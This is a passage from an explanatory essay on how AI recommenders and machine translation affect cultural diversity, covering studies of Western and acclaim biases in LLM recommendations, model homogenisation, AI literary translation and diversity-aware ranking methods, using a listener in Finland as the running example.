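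The last row shows that training doesn't have to favour the more common answer. If the people comparing answers enjoy an unexpected suggestion, the rarer film can become the more likely recommendation. In practice they judge whole answers, including tone and layout, so the effect on any particular film may be accidental. Real training also only approximates the formula, and a chatbot may search the web or remember earlier conversations.

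### Western films by default

*Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (Andre, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model recommends when it knows almost nothing about the user. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, a list of 500 of the highest-rated films on IMDb and asked it to pick and rank 20 for a user. The prompt either gave one attribute of the user, such as nationality, or none. The study defined "Western" films as those mainly from North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand, and its figures are averages over five runs.

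| User in the prompt | Share of Western films in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| No description | 91.3% |
| An American | 94.0% |
| A German | 91.3% |
| A Muslim | 85.3% |
| A Chinese | 48.0% |
| A Japanese | 22.0% |
| An African | 96.0% |

Andre and colleagues conclude that the model has a default preference for Western content. That may well be true, but they don't report how many of the 500 films were Western. If 450 were, picking at random would give 90% Western films, and the model would have added almost nothing to the list's bias. If 350 were, the model's default preference would be considerable.

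The paper calls the African figure anomalous and suggests that a quirk of the training data may explain it. A simpler possible explanation is that the list contained hardly any African films. The figure differs from the one for the user with no description by only about one film in 20.

The Japanese figure shows that the model can move far from its default, but it did so in response to nationality rather than taste. A Japanese user who loves Hollywood would get four or five Western films out of 20. Gender had a similar effect on the 4B version of the model, where action films made up 35% of the picks for a user with no description and 14.8% for "a girl". When the team told the 12B version that the user was a fan of action films, its lists for different groups generally became more alike, so it seems to rely on group membership mainly when it has no better information about the user.

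The category "Western" is too broad to be very useful for our viewer in Finland. A list of twenty Hollywood films and a list of twenty Finnish ones would both score 100% Western.

Other audits have found that AI models favour Western places. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), AI assistants put the United States among their top three wine regions for every group of users, and the Chinese model DeepSeek leaned towards European cities when asked about weekend trips. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 20 million ChatGPT queries, in which ChatGPT ranked wealthier, Western regions higher on questions such as where people are more beautiful. Neither audit covers films or books, so both are only indirect evidence of what models recommend in those areas.

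People also reveal things about themselves by how they write. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked them to recommend 20. The larger Llama 3.1 model picked 5.9 more Indian restaurants on average when the request mixed Hindi and English than when it was in American English. The larger gpt-oss model showed no significant difference.

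If models recommend films the way they recommend restaurants, a request in Finnish might bring more Finnish titles. But the model's answers may be less accurate in Finnish than in English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about local culture when asked in the local language and in English. Models did clearly better in the local language for Chinese and French, but for most other languages they did as well or better in English. They also tended to do better in the language of their developers' region, so a model from a Finnish developer might do better in Finnish.

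Giving the model a listening history doesn't remove every bias. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) had three models describe people's musical tastes from their listening on Deezer. The 64 participants, all Deezer employees, rated how well each description fitted them. Descriptions based on more rap got lower ratings with all three models, even after the team controlled for listeners' tastes. Those based on more American tracks got higher ratings, but that analysis lacked those controls. A service that relies on such profiles, as YouTube Music partly does, may represent some listeners' tastes less accurately than others'.

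### Acclaimed films against popular ones

There is good evidence that recommenders trained on clicks and plays favour works that are already popular, but language models may be different. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, tested this with 200 films. Eighty were in a ranking that combines critics' lists and polls but were not among the top box-office earners, 80 were top earners missing from that ranking, and 40 were on both lists.

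Eight models each had to choose the title they "preferred" in 20,000 pairs. The table shows how often they chose a film with only critical acclaim over one with only commercial success.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4) | 70.3% | 87.8% |
| Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6) | 65.6% | 77.7% |
| Mistral (Small 3.2, Large 3) | 77.1% | 84.1% |
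| Alibaba (Qwen2.5-Turbo, Qwen2.5-Plus) | 66.3% | 79.7% |

The acclaimed films had a median of about 26,000 votes on IMDb, compared with about 313,000 for the hits. If the models simply favoured films that get more attention, the hits should have ranked higher. The overall top five included *Pather Panchali*, a Bengali film from 1955, and the bottom five included *The Angry Birds Movie* and *Cars 2*.

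Greater knowledge of obscure films could explain why larger OpenAI and Mistral models favour acclaimed films, since only the obscure ones gained much ground on the hits. It doesn't fully explain the Anthropic and Alibaba results, where famous films that critics also admire gained on the hits by similar amounts, because even small models must have been trained on plenty of text about *The Godfather*. Jee and Shaw can't say what else changes with size.

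The effect may also have less to do with critics than the name "critical acclaim orientation" suggests. Ordinary IMDb users also rated the acclaimed films higher than the hits, with median ratings of 7.8 and 7.0. After Jee and Shaw adjusted for a film's era, number of votes and user rating, the hits' disadvantage relative to films on both lists shrank from 1.19 standard deviations to 0.15. Much of what the models picked up seems to be how much people liked a film rather than how many people saw it. Films with more votes still did somewhat better, so fame also matters.

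This complicates the claim that AI merely amplifies the popular. A collaborative filter learns that millions of people watched *Cars 2*, while a language model also learns what they wrote about it, so it could recommend a film that few people in Finland have seen. Of the 80 acclaimed films, 68 were not in English, compared with 11 of the 80 hits, so choosing an acclaimed film in this test usually meant choosing one in another language. However, Jee and Shaw deliberately spread the acclaimed films over many languages. A model that could name any film might name far fewer that are not in English.

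These films are also obscure only by box-office standards. They are in the top 500 of an English-language critics' ranking, which leans towards Western Europe and North America. Most Finnish films are on neither list. A model that recommends the same few hundred classics to everyone would still concentrate viewing, though on better films.

People don't normally ask a chatbot which of two films it prefers. When Jee and Shaw told the four larger models that they were recommending a film to a general audience, the rankings changed a great deal. Their rank correlation with the rankings from the "prefer" wording was only about 0.26 to 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Rankings from differently worded questions about preference or taste correlated at about 0.85. The low correlation doesn't show which films gained, though "a general audience" sounds like a request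 for hits. An ordinary request such as "what should I watch tonight?" might produce rankings somewhere between those from the "prefer" and "general audience" wordings.

Tests of actual recommendations give mixed results. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* found that GPT-4 matched or beat traditional recommenders while balancing novelty and diversity. That model is now several generations old, and the study excluded any title outside its data sets, even a real one such as an obscure Finnish novel. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models often have weaker popularity bias than traditional systems but may also amplify it.

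What a model recommends may depend heavily on the tools it has. *τ-Rec-Books* (November 2026), a benchmark, tests a current model as an agent that questions a user and then searches a catalogue of books. The agent's recommendations were far more concentrated on the most popular matching books when it could search by structured fields than when it searched by keyword. In the catalogue, 83% of records are in English. A chatbot connected to such a catalogue could recommend mostly Anglo-American bestsellers, even if the model had learned a lot about Bengali cinema.

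Prestige can also distort recommendations. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) found that 39.2% of eight models' recommendations changed when only the signs of a paper's prestige changed. A prize at Cannes might have a similar effect on film recommendations. A director whose work never reaches the festivals would then do about as badly with a language model as with a conventional recommender, though for a different reason.

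### Varied people, similar models

If different models gave different answers, their biases might partly cancel out across a population. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preferences with the answers of 21 models. The study surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday requests, such as for writing help or travel recommendations. For each request, participants chose from four answers, three of which reflected different values, for example religious tradition, secular reason or a balance of the two.

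People within each country differed widely. When the models wrote freely in English, their answers almost always scored as secular and individualistic, within a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. Some of the spread among people is probably noise, since each person answered only 20 requests, but noise wouldn't explain why 21 models from different developers all scored that way.

If the candidate answers in preference training are all this similar, the people choosing between them can't express a preference for anything else. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. An answer can also stay rare even if it earns the highest reward. By the earlier formula, if the base model names a Finnish film once in 1,000 answers, a reward 1 higher than all the others (with β = 0.5) raises this only to about 0.7%.

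To address this, the team had one model write four answers together and told it that they should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one answer reflecting traditional values then rose from 15% to 60%. The team also trained models towards particular values. Models trained on ordinary answers, even answers from 21 models, beat the originals about as often as chance, while those trained on the deliberately varied answers won roughly 70–90% of the time.

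Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, with two thirds of the comparisons in languages other than English. The data set is about values in general conversation, but the same method could work for culture, for example by showing annotators a Finnish, a Nigerian and an American film side by side. Developers would still have to decide how to handle the disagreements they recorded, which is a question for pluralistic alignment.

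*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of similarity between models, gave models 100 open-ended requests 50 times each and measured how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

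Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated answers are the wrong comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and format, so they will look similar even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Such pairs typically had a similarity score of about 0.7, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The answers therefore do converge, but less than it first appeared.

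It is also unclear whether people would give more varied answers, because they have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect people's answers on a crowdsourcing site, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compares people's answers with those of six older models. When asked to write about a successful country, 8% of people chose an African one, but only one of the models ever did. The models mostly chose Asian countries, so their narrow choices don't always favour the West. When asked which language a Spanish speaker should learn next, 56% of people suggested English and no model did.

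The most direct evidence for films comes from a small personal project. *Making a List of 50 Lesbian Film Titles* asked ChatGPT-5 for such a list 25 times. Seventeen titles appeared more than 20 times each, taking up over a quarter of all the places. Wikipedia, Reddit and IMDb were the most frequent sources, well ahead of specialist queer publications. A human critic who made the same list 25 times would probably repeat even more titles, but there are many critics and they disagree. If most people consult one of a few similar models, the same 17 films could end up on most lists.

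*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) examines what happens when models respond to each other. One model draws a picture from a description, another describes the picture, and the new description goes back to the first. The pictures in each loop generally stopped changing much after about two rounds, but different loops could still settle on different pictures, so this is weak evidence of homogenisation.

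### Asking for something else

An obvious reply is that users can ask for something else. Our viewer can't ask a streaming service's home page for a 1950s Finnish comedy that their grandmother might have seen, but they can ask a chatbot. People can't name traditions they have never heard of, but they can ask a chatbot to suggest some, which partly solves that problem.

There is evidence that rewording a request can produce less typical answers. In the Gemma test, a single word in the request reduced the share of Western films from 91% to 22%. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and all five made the answers more varied by most measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify.

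However, the number of different ideas rose only from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to about 4.0, which could be due to chance. If film recommendations behave the same way, people who ask for something unusual may all get the same few unusual films.

Requests can also fail. In the study of academic papers, mild instructions to ignore prestige backfired in the leading commercial models. Instructions also reduced mentions of prestige more quickly than its influence on the choices, so users might believe they had solved the problem when they hadn't. No wording will help if the model has learned almost nothing about Sámi cinema and can't look it up.

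There seems to be no reliable public figure for how often people ask for something else. MFour, a market-research company that tracks what people ask ChatGPT about entertainment, gives examples such as "Give me a good movie to watch" and "list of good movies". The company chose these examples, so they don't show what is typical, but the answer to requests like these depends almost entirely on the model's default.

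In the earlier example with films A and B, suppose one person in ten asks for something different. Even if all of them got film B, its share would rise only from 8% to about 17%, less than half of the 40% it had before preference training.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that developers can also ask for variety themselves, by adding such wording to the instructions a model receives before the user types anything. Everyone would then get more varied suggestions, including people who just wanted the safest choice.

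## What machine translation does to the circulation and style of works

A chatbot may tell a reader in Finland that an Estonian novel would suit them perfectly, but this is little use if nobody has translated it into Finnish. Publishers choose which works to translate largely on cost, and translators then decide how to render the language. AI affects both decisions, and it could improve the first while making the second worse.

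### What a translation costs

Literary translators in the United States earned an average of 13 cents a word in a 2022 Authors Guild survey reported by Publishers Weekly, though the largest group earned 10 cents or less. At the average rate, an 80,000-word novel costs $10,400 to translate. The publisher pays this once, however many copies it sells. If a German edition sells 20,000 copies, the translation adds 52 cents to the cost of each. At the same rate, it adds $13 a copy to an Estonian edition that sells 800, which may be more than the publisher earns on each one.

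The five largest American publishers have about 80% of the overall book market, but independent and nonprofit presses published 86% of works in translation, according to a 2019 analysis cited by Publishers Weekly.

AI makes the first draft far cheaper. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) spent $400 on subscriptions to two AI agents for an experiment that included translating the openings of 15 novels, about 115,000 words. That is roughly a third of a cent per word. At this rate, translating the 80,000-word novel would cost about $280, or 35 cents per Estonian copy instead of $13. Paying someone to correct the result would cost more, but small languages should in principle gain the most from cheap translation, because they have the fewest buyers to share the cost.

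### Which languages the commercial services cover

So far, the services have mostly started with large languages. Amazon's Kindle Translate, which is free for authors who self-publish e-books, launched in November 2025. According to Slator's *Kindle Translate How Amazon Wants to Create AI-Translated eBooks in 72 Hours*, it first translated between English and Spanish and from German into English. In a June 2026 update to its original announcement, Amazon (2025) extended the service to translate Spanish, German, French, Italian and Portuguese to and from English.

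Amazon also reports that thousands of authors have used it, and that customers have read millions of translated pages and given the books more than four stars on average. Millions of pages is not many for thousands of authors. If customers have read five million pages and a novel has 300, they have read the equivalent of about 17,000 novels, or fewer than six for each of 3,000 authors. The ratings come from people who could read a sample before buying, so they are weak evidence about the translations that put readers off.

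Traditional publishers are experimenting too. Ferstler and colleagues mention that Veen Bosch & Keuning, the largest Dutch trade publisher, announced AI-assisted translation of a limited number of books into English. The Japanese publisher Shogakukan has released an app for American and Canadian readers with AI-assisted English versions of light novels, a popular kind of short novel. In Daily Baltic's *AI is making inroads into book translation and illustration* (2026), the editor-in-chief of an Estonian publishing house says AI has entered book translation. Amazon's audiobook company, Audible, also began offering AI narration in several languages a few months before Kindle Translate appeared, according to Resultsense's *Amazon Launches AI Translation for Self-Published Kindle Books* (2025).

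Authors who write in Finnish or Estonian can't use Kindle Translate. According to its help pages, Amazon requires the original to be in one of six supported languages and advises against including passages in any other language, which the system may mistranslate. A novel whose characters switch between Spanish and Quechua would therefore be a poor candidate, even though its main language, Spanish, is supported.

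The languages a translation service covers can skew circulation even when no books are removed. Suppose a Spanish-language bookshop stocks 1,000 translated novels, 600 from English and 400 from other languages. Kindle Translate then adds 2,000 more, all from English, because that is the only language it translates into Spanish. The share from other languages falls from 40% to about 13%.

| Translated novels in the Spanish shop | Before | After |
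|---|---|---|
| From English | 600 | 2,600 |
| From other languages | 400 | 400 |
| Share from other languages | 40% | 13% |

In an English-language shop, the same service can only add books translated from other languages. It could make English speakers' choices more international and Spanish speakers' choices less so. The Commission's study already found few EU titles among the most popular books on platforms aimed at a global audience.

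Companies do not prioritize languages solely by number of speakers. Vanmassenhove (2025) points out in *Losing our Tail, Again* that Bengali is the seventh most spoken language in the world but is not among the 50 for which companies most often adapt their products.

### English as the intermediate language

Of the 30 possible directions of translation among six languages, Kindle Translate offers ten, all into or out of English. An Italian novel could reach Portuguese readers through the service only by way of an English version. Human publishers have also long translated books indirectly. A publisher who can't find a translator from Estonian may hire one who works from the English edition.

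Each extra translation step can lose something that the first and last languages share. French and Finnish both distinguish a familiar "you" (*tu*, *sinä*) from a formal one (*vous*, *te*). When two characters in a French novel switch from *vous* to *tu*, a Finnish translator can reproduce the switch. Someone who translates from the English edition finds "you" in both places and may miss the change. Translating into English can also add information. The Finnish pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she", so an English translator usually has to choose, and every translation made from the English repeats that choice.

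Language models can translate Finnish into Estonian without this detour, but researchers often test them on translation from English. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) uses a test set of 960 English passages with human translations into 54 languages and regional varieties. These include Finnish and Estonian but no Sámi language, and a system could do well on the test while translating badly between Finnish and Estonian.

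### Why the likeliest word tends to be a common one

At each step, a translation system gives every possible next word a probability, based on the original and on what it has written so far. Older systems in particular then look for the most likely sentence. Suppose human translators into Finnish render "gloomy" as *synkkä* 60% of the time, *kolkko* 30% and *ankea* 10%, and the context gives no reason to prefer one. A system that always picks the most likely word will write *synkkä* every time. No single choice is wrong, but the entropy of the translations, a measure of their variety, falls from 1.3 bits to 0.

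Choosing words at random in proportion to their probabilities would keep the 60–30–10 split, but it would also produce unlikely words that are mistakes. Marmonier and colleagues tested the larger version of NLLB, an older translation system, using an error scale from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). Its average score was 6.9 when it searched for the likeliest sentence and 13.3 when it chose at random. Current language models also go through preference training, which can sharpen the probabilities further, as in the example with films A and B.

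Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019) made the first careful measurements of the resulting loss of vocabulary in *Lost in Translation*. They trained several systems on about 1.5 million pairs of sentences from the European Parliament, then had the systems translate the same sentences again. Because the systems had been trained on the correct translations, any loss of vocabulary came from the method and not from unfamiliar material. One system was a transformer, the design most of today's language models use, and the ratio of different words to all words was 63% lower in its French than in the human French.

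Part of that loss came from a technical limit, because those neural systems could only use whole words from a fixed list. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, let new systems build words out of smaller pieces, and the gap for the French transformer shrank to 31%. All nine of their measures still showed less variety in the machine translations. The forms of the French word for "president" show what disappeared:

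| Form | Human French | Transformer's French |
|---|---|---|
| *président* (masculine) | 93,774 | 92,946 |
| *présidents* (masculine plural) | 2,029 | 1,952 |
| *présidente* (feminine) | 1,490 | 617 |
| *présidentes* (feminine plural) | 8 | 0 |

The English word "president" doesn't show gender, so a translation system must infer it from context, and when the context is unclear the masculine is the safer guess. The feminine singular, *présidente*, lost almost 60% of its uses. This is more serious than a shortage of synonyms, since calling a woman *président* can be a grammatical or factual error.

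These were small systems trained on parliamentary speeches, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's models translate novels. The overall change in vocabulary was also modest by one measure, with words outside the 2,000 most common making up 13.6% of the human French and 11.8% of the transformer's. Of the three designs in the 2021 experiment, the transformer kept the most variety by most measures and produced the best translations, which suggests that better systems may lose less of it.

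In a 2025 position paper, Vanmassenhove warns that losses could accumulate as new systems learn from text that older ones wrote. In the table, *présidente* falls from 1.5% of all forms to 0.6%. If each generation learned only from the previous one's output and lost the form at the same rate, the share would be about 0.3% after two generations and 0.1% after three. But developers also train on human writing, and people keep inventing words. Vanmassenhove cites an estimate that English was gaining about 8,500 words a year before language models arrived.

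### How readers judge recent translations

Language models translate less stiffly than earlier systems. Marmonier and colleagues tested eight systems, including six language models, and found that human translations were still less literal than those of all eight, though the newer models came much closer. When models revised their own translations several times, each version was less literal than the last. When they edited human drafts, however, they tended to leave literal phrasing alone and rewrite idiomatic phrasing, so a publisher who uses AI to polish a human translation might lose some of its best lines.

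Ferstler and colleagues recruited 15 keen readers to compare human and machine translations into English of the openings of 15 recent novels, originally in French, Polish or Japanese. The human translations were the published ones, and the machine translations came from a system in which two leading models of early 2026 drafted, reviewed and revised each passage. Two people read both versions of each opening, about 30 pages each, without knowing which was which, and later compared them again in passages of about 300 words.

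| | Human translation | AI translation |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred after reading the whole opening | 19 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Preferred passage by passage | 522 of 772 | 250 of 772 |
| Words highlighted as good, per 1,000 | 108 | 69 |
| Words highlighted as poor, per 1,000 | 43 | 101 |

The first result could be due to chance, but the second is statistically significant. Readers couldn't reliably tell which version was which, even after seeing both (17 correct guesses out of 30). In 28 of the 30 comparisons, they thought the version they preferred was the human one. Prejudice against AI may partly explain this, but readers who can't identify the AI version can't consistently rate it lower for being AI.

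Readers' preferences varied widely between books. They preferred the AI version in 4% of the passages of one novel and 88% of another, so choosing a particular human translator can be riskier than choosing between humans and machines.

The AI translations scored higher than the human ones on every automatic measure in the study. On one, which uses a language model's answers to questions about a translation's quality, the AI versions scored 0.996 and the human ones 0.920. A developer who trained a system to score well on such a measure could move its translations further from what these readers wanted.

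English is also the easiest case. In a small follow-up, five native speakers compared human and AI translations of a Japanese novel into Spanish, French and Polish, and of a Polish novel into Japanese. They preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages. In one Polish passage, the human translator wrote *nekrolog* (obituary), while the AI wrote a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles". One reader mistakenly rejected *librerías de viejo*, an established expression for "second-hand bookshops", as unidiomatic in any variety of Spanish. Five readers and two novels prove little about translation in general, but the result is discouraging for smaller languages, which have less text for a model to learn from than Polish or Japanese.

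### Translating a kalakukko

A Finnish novel might contain the sentence *Mummo pakkasi evääksi kalakukon*, in which a grandmother packs a *kalakukko*, a rye loaf with fish baked inside, for somebody's journey. The loaf is a speciality of the Savo region, and its name literally means "fish rooster".

| Method | English version | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Grandma packed a fish rooster for the journey. | The parts of the name | The meaning, since Finns picture a loaf and not a rooster |
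| Local equivalent | Grandma packed a pasty for the journey. | The homeliness of the food and the pace of the sentence | The fish, the rye and Finland |
| Explanation | Grandma packed a kalakukko, a rye loaf with fish baked inside, for the journey. | The name and the facts | The pace, and the sense that everyone knows what a kalakukko is |

A translator can also leave *kalakukko* unexplained, which keeps the pace and the foreign word but leaves the reader to guess what it means. *Enhancing Low-Resource Minority Language Translation with LLMs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adds the option of coining a new term, which translators of minority languages in China have used. Dialect is even harder to translate. If the grandmother says *mie* for "I" instead of the standard *minä*, Finnish readers can tell roughly where she comes from. English has only "I", and giving her a Scottish accent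 would suggest that she comes from Scotland.

The benchmark *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives its top mark to a translation that adapts to the target culture "without any conflicts" while perfectly retaining the core cultural elements. Both goals are reasonable, but translating *kalakukko* as "pasty" meets only the first, and leaving the word unexplained meets only the second.

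### Smooth or foreign

In a lecture in 1813, the German philosopher Friedrich Schleiermacher said that a translator can bring the author to the reader, by writing as the author might have written in the reader's language, or bring the reader to the author, by letting the foreign language and culture show. He preferred the second. In 1995 the American translation scholar Lawrence Venuti made this choice a political question. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) summarises Venuti's terms. Domestication adapts a text to the norms of the target culture to make it readable, while foreignisation keeps elements of the source culture to keep the difference visible. Venuti objected that fluent translation makes foreign books look as though they had been written in the reader's own country.

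Training translation systems on readers' preferences seems to favour domestication. When readers in the English experiment preferred the human version of a whole opening, they mentioned its smoothness in 15 of 19 cases. One reader complained that the Latin phrase *manu militari* was out of place in the AI version of a French novel and preferred the human translator's "roughly shoved by a man in uniform". A system trained on many such judgments would learn to remove such phrases.

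Under the pluralism target, this is a loss. If cheap translation brings English readers novels from fifty countries, all in the same easy prose, the books have more variety of origin but differ less from one another, which Stirling calls lower disparity. A recommender that measured diversity by counting countries would record the increase in variety but not the fall in disparity.

However, readers don't always want the smooth version. In one passage of a Japanese novel, they preferred the AI's "bento containers" to the human translator's "plastic containers". Tastes can also change with exposure, so someone who has seen the word *kalakukko* in three novels may no longer want it translated as "pasty". Since AI makes a second version cheap to produce, an e-book could offer both, although most people would probably read whichever opened first.

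Venuti's argument for foreignisation doesn't excuse clumsy translation. In the AI version of a Polish novel, a man's "legs refuse obedience". The phrase is an ordinary idiom in Polish, so the literal English makes the author sound odder than they do in Polish. Foreignisation requires a translator to tell which oddities are in the original and which come from translating too literally.

### Human translators and the alternative of no translation

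Human translators smooth texts too. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way cite research in which English translations by people used simpler language than comparable books written in English. Vitalii Vlasiuk reanalysed the passages from the readers' experiment summarised in The Publisher's *Readers can’t spot AI translations but still prefer humans* (2026). Vlasiuk found that AI systems kept 89–98% of the units of meaning, while the published translators reworked the text far more. Although Vlasiuk is an AI engineer and company founder, he doesn't treat this as a victory for AI, and argues that AI judges struggle to value a distinctive literary voice.

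*Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026), an analysis of more than 130,000 paragraphs, likewise found that more fluent translations tended to score lower for faithfulness, most clearly among human translations. This is only modest support, because it scored faithfulness with an automatic measure that did not match readers' judgments in the experiment. Human translators do differ from models in that there are many of them, with different habits. If a few similar models translate most books, the same habits will appear in most translations.

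A stronger reply is that many books will never get a human translation. If a reader in Finland wants an Estonian novel that would sell 300 copies, the choice is between a flawed AI version and none. It is hard to see how leaving the book unread helps cultural diversity. The reply is weaker when a publisher could have paid a human translator but chose not to, or when a cheap version removes the reason to commission a better one later.

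Translators' associations are mostly worried about those cases. Facchini (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*, reports on a survey of 1,785 people by CEATL, the European Council of Literary Translators' Associations. More than 77% had a negative view of where generative AI is taking translation and publishing, and 37% had considered leaving the profession. Nearly 30% had fewer assignments and blamed AI, while about half saw no change. The respondents have an obvious interest in the matter, but about 70% had tried or used AI in connection with their work.

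CEATL's president, Francesca Novajra, accepts using machines for research and finding individual phrases, but rejects running a whole book through one and settling for a "good enough" result. The dispute is largely about post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. In CEATL's 2023 survey (CEATL 2024), about 10% of respondents had ever been asked to do this, and by 2026 about a third had. Most of them declined, and nearly three quarters of those who accepted earned less than for ordinary translation.

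Post-editing affects style as well as pay. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) cites a study of an earlier generation of systems, which found that edited literary texts remained closer in style to the machine's draft than to human translations. A translation credited to a person may therefore still be closer in style to machine translation.

Losing translators could also affect which books are published abroad, because a translator from a small language is often the person who tells a foreign publisher that a book exists and is worth reading. Kindle Translate will translate an eligible book when its author asks, but it doesn't recommend books to foreign publishers.

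## How a recommender can be built to aim at diversity

After someone translates an Estonian novel into Finnish, a bookshop's recommender still has to show it to readers. Engineers can make this more likely in several ways. Some methods stay close to what the user already likes, while others start from a view of what a whole population should encounter.

To compare them, suppose that 70% of the songs our listener in Finland has played are in English and 30% are in Finnish. The service has ten slots to fill. Its ranking model gives the best English-language song a relevance score of 0.90, the next 0.88, and so on down to 0.72 for the tenth. The best Finnish songs score 0.70, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.64, and a song in Northern Sámi scores 0.40. If the service picks the ten highest-scoring songs, all ten are in English, although 30% of the songs the listener has played are in Finnish.

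### Avoiding songs that are too alike

One remedy is maximal marginal relevance, which Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026) describe in *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* as a foundational method, first developed for document search. It fills the list one slot at a time, always adding the song with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar song already on the list

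where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts.

Suppose λ is 0.5, and the engineers give two songs a similarity of 1 if they are in the same language and 0 otherwise. The top English song takes the first slot. For the second slot, the next English song scores 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.06, while the best Finnish song scores 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 and takes it. The Sámi song takes the third slot with 0.20. Every remaining song now shares a language with something on the list, so they all get the same penalty, and the last seven slots go to English songs.

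The result is eight English songs, one Finnish and one Sámi. The listener gets a language they have never played, but less Finnish than they normally choose, because the formula penalizes a second Finnish song as much as a ninth English one. With λ at 0.9, the list has nine English songs, one Finnish and no Sámi. The definition of similarity matters just as much. If the engineers had compared how songs sound, the method might have picked ten American songs in ten genres.

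### Matching the listener's past

A list is calibrated if it reflects a user's various interests in appropriate proportions, as *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (2022) explains. The usual method comes from Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, who proposed it in 2018. Let p(g) be the share of language g in the listener's history and q(g) its share of the list. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

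KL = Σ p(g) ln(p(g) / q̃(g)), where q̃(g) = (1 − α)q(g) + αp(g)

The small number α, which according to *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) is normally 0.01, prevents a division by zero when the list leaves out a language. The service then looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × KL

so here a larger λ means more weight on calibration.

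| Songs on the list | KL divergence from the history |
|---|---|
| 10 English | 1.13 |
| 9 English, 1 Finnish | 0.15 |
| 8 English, 2 Finnish | 0.03 |
| 7 English, 3 Finnish | 0 |
| 6 English, 4 Finnish | 0.02 |
| 7 English, 2 Finnish, 1 Northern Sámi | 0.12 |

With λ at 0.9, the service picks seven English songs and three Finnish ones. Calibration penalizes leaving out Finnish altogether far more than including one Finnish song too many, so it protects a person's smaller interests well.

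The last row shows that calibration preserves a listener's existing taste but does not widen it. The listener's history contains no Sámi songs, so the formula counts a Sámi song as an error that takes a slot from a language the listener does play. If the listener plays all ten songs equally often, next month's history will again be 70% English and 30% Finnish. Like the measure of local bias described earlier, calibration takes the history as given, even if the service itself has reduced the share of Finnish songs in it.

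*Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a variant that could widen taste. Domain experts set a target for the whole system, and engineers combine it with each user's history. Suppose the experts chose 40% English, 40% Finnish and 20% Sámi, and this listener's history was 70% English and 30% Finnish. Weighting the two equally would give a combined target of 55% English, 35% Finnish and 10% Sámi. Adding a Sámi song would then bring the list closer to the combined target, but only because the experts had included Sámi.

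### Guaranteeing a share

A blunter method is to set a minimum share. The service chooses the songs with the highest total relevance, provided the list includes at least a set number from each protected category. This works like the legal quotas for European films, but applies to the list of recommendations instead of the catalogue. If the rule requires at least four Finnish songs and one Sámi song, the service fills the ten slots as follows.

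| Method | English | Finnish | Northern Sámi | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest relevance | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8.10 |
| Maximal marginal relevance (λ = 0.5) | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7.74 |
| Calibration (λ = 0.9) | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7.92 |
| At least four Finnish and one Sámi | 5 | 4 | 1 | 7.38 |

Calibration lowers predicted relevance by about 2%, and the minimum share lowers it by about 9%. The minimum share is the only one of these methods that guarantees a result whatever the listener has played before, but this also means it doesn't take into account how much they like Finnish music. Someone who hates it still gets four Finnish songs, and the Finnish part of the rule changes nothing for someone who plays only Finnish music. The rule also allows all four songs to be by the same famous band, and all the protected songs to be at the bottom of the page.

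### Comparing the list with an ideal

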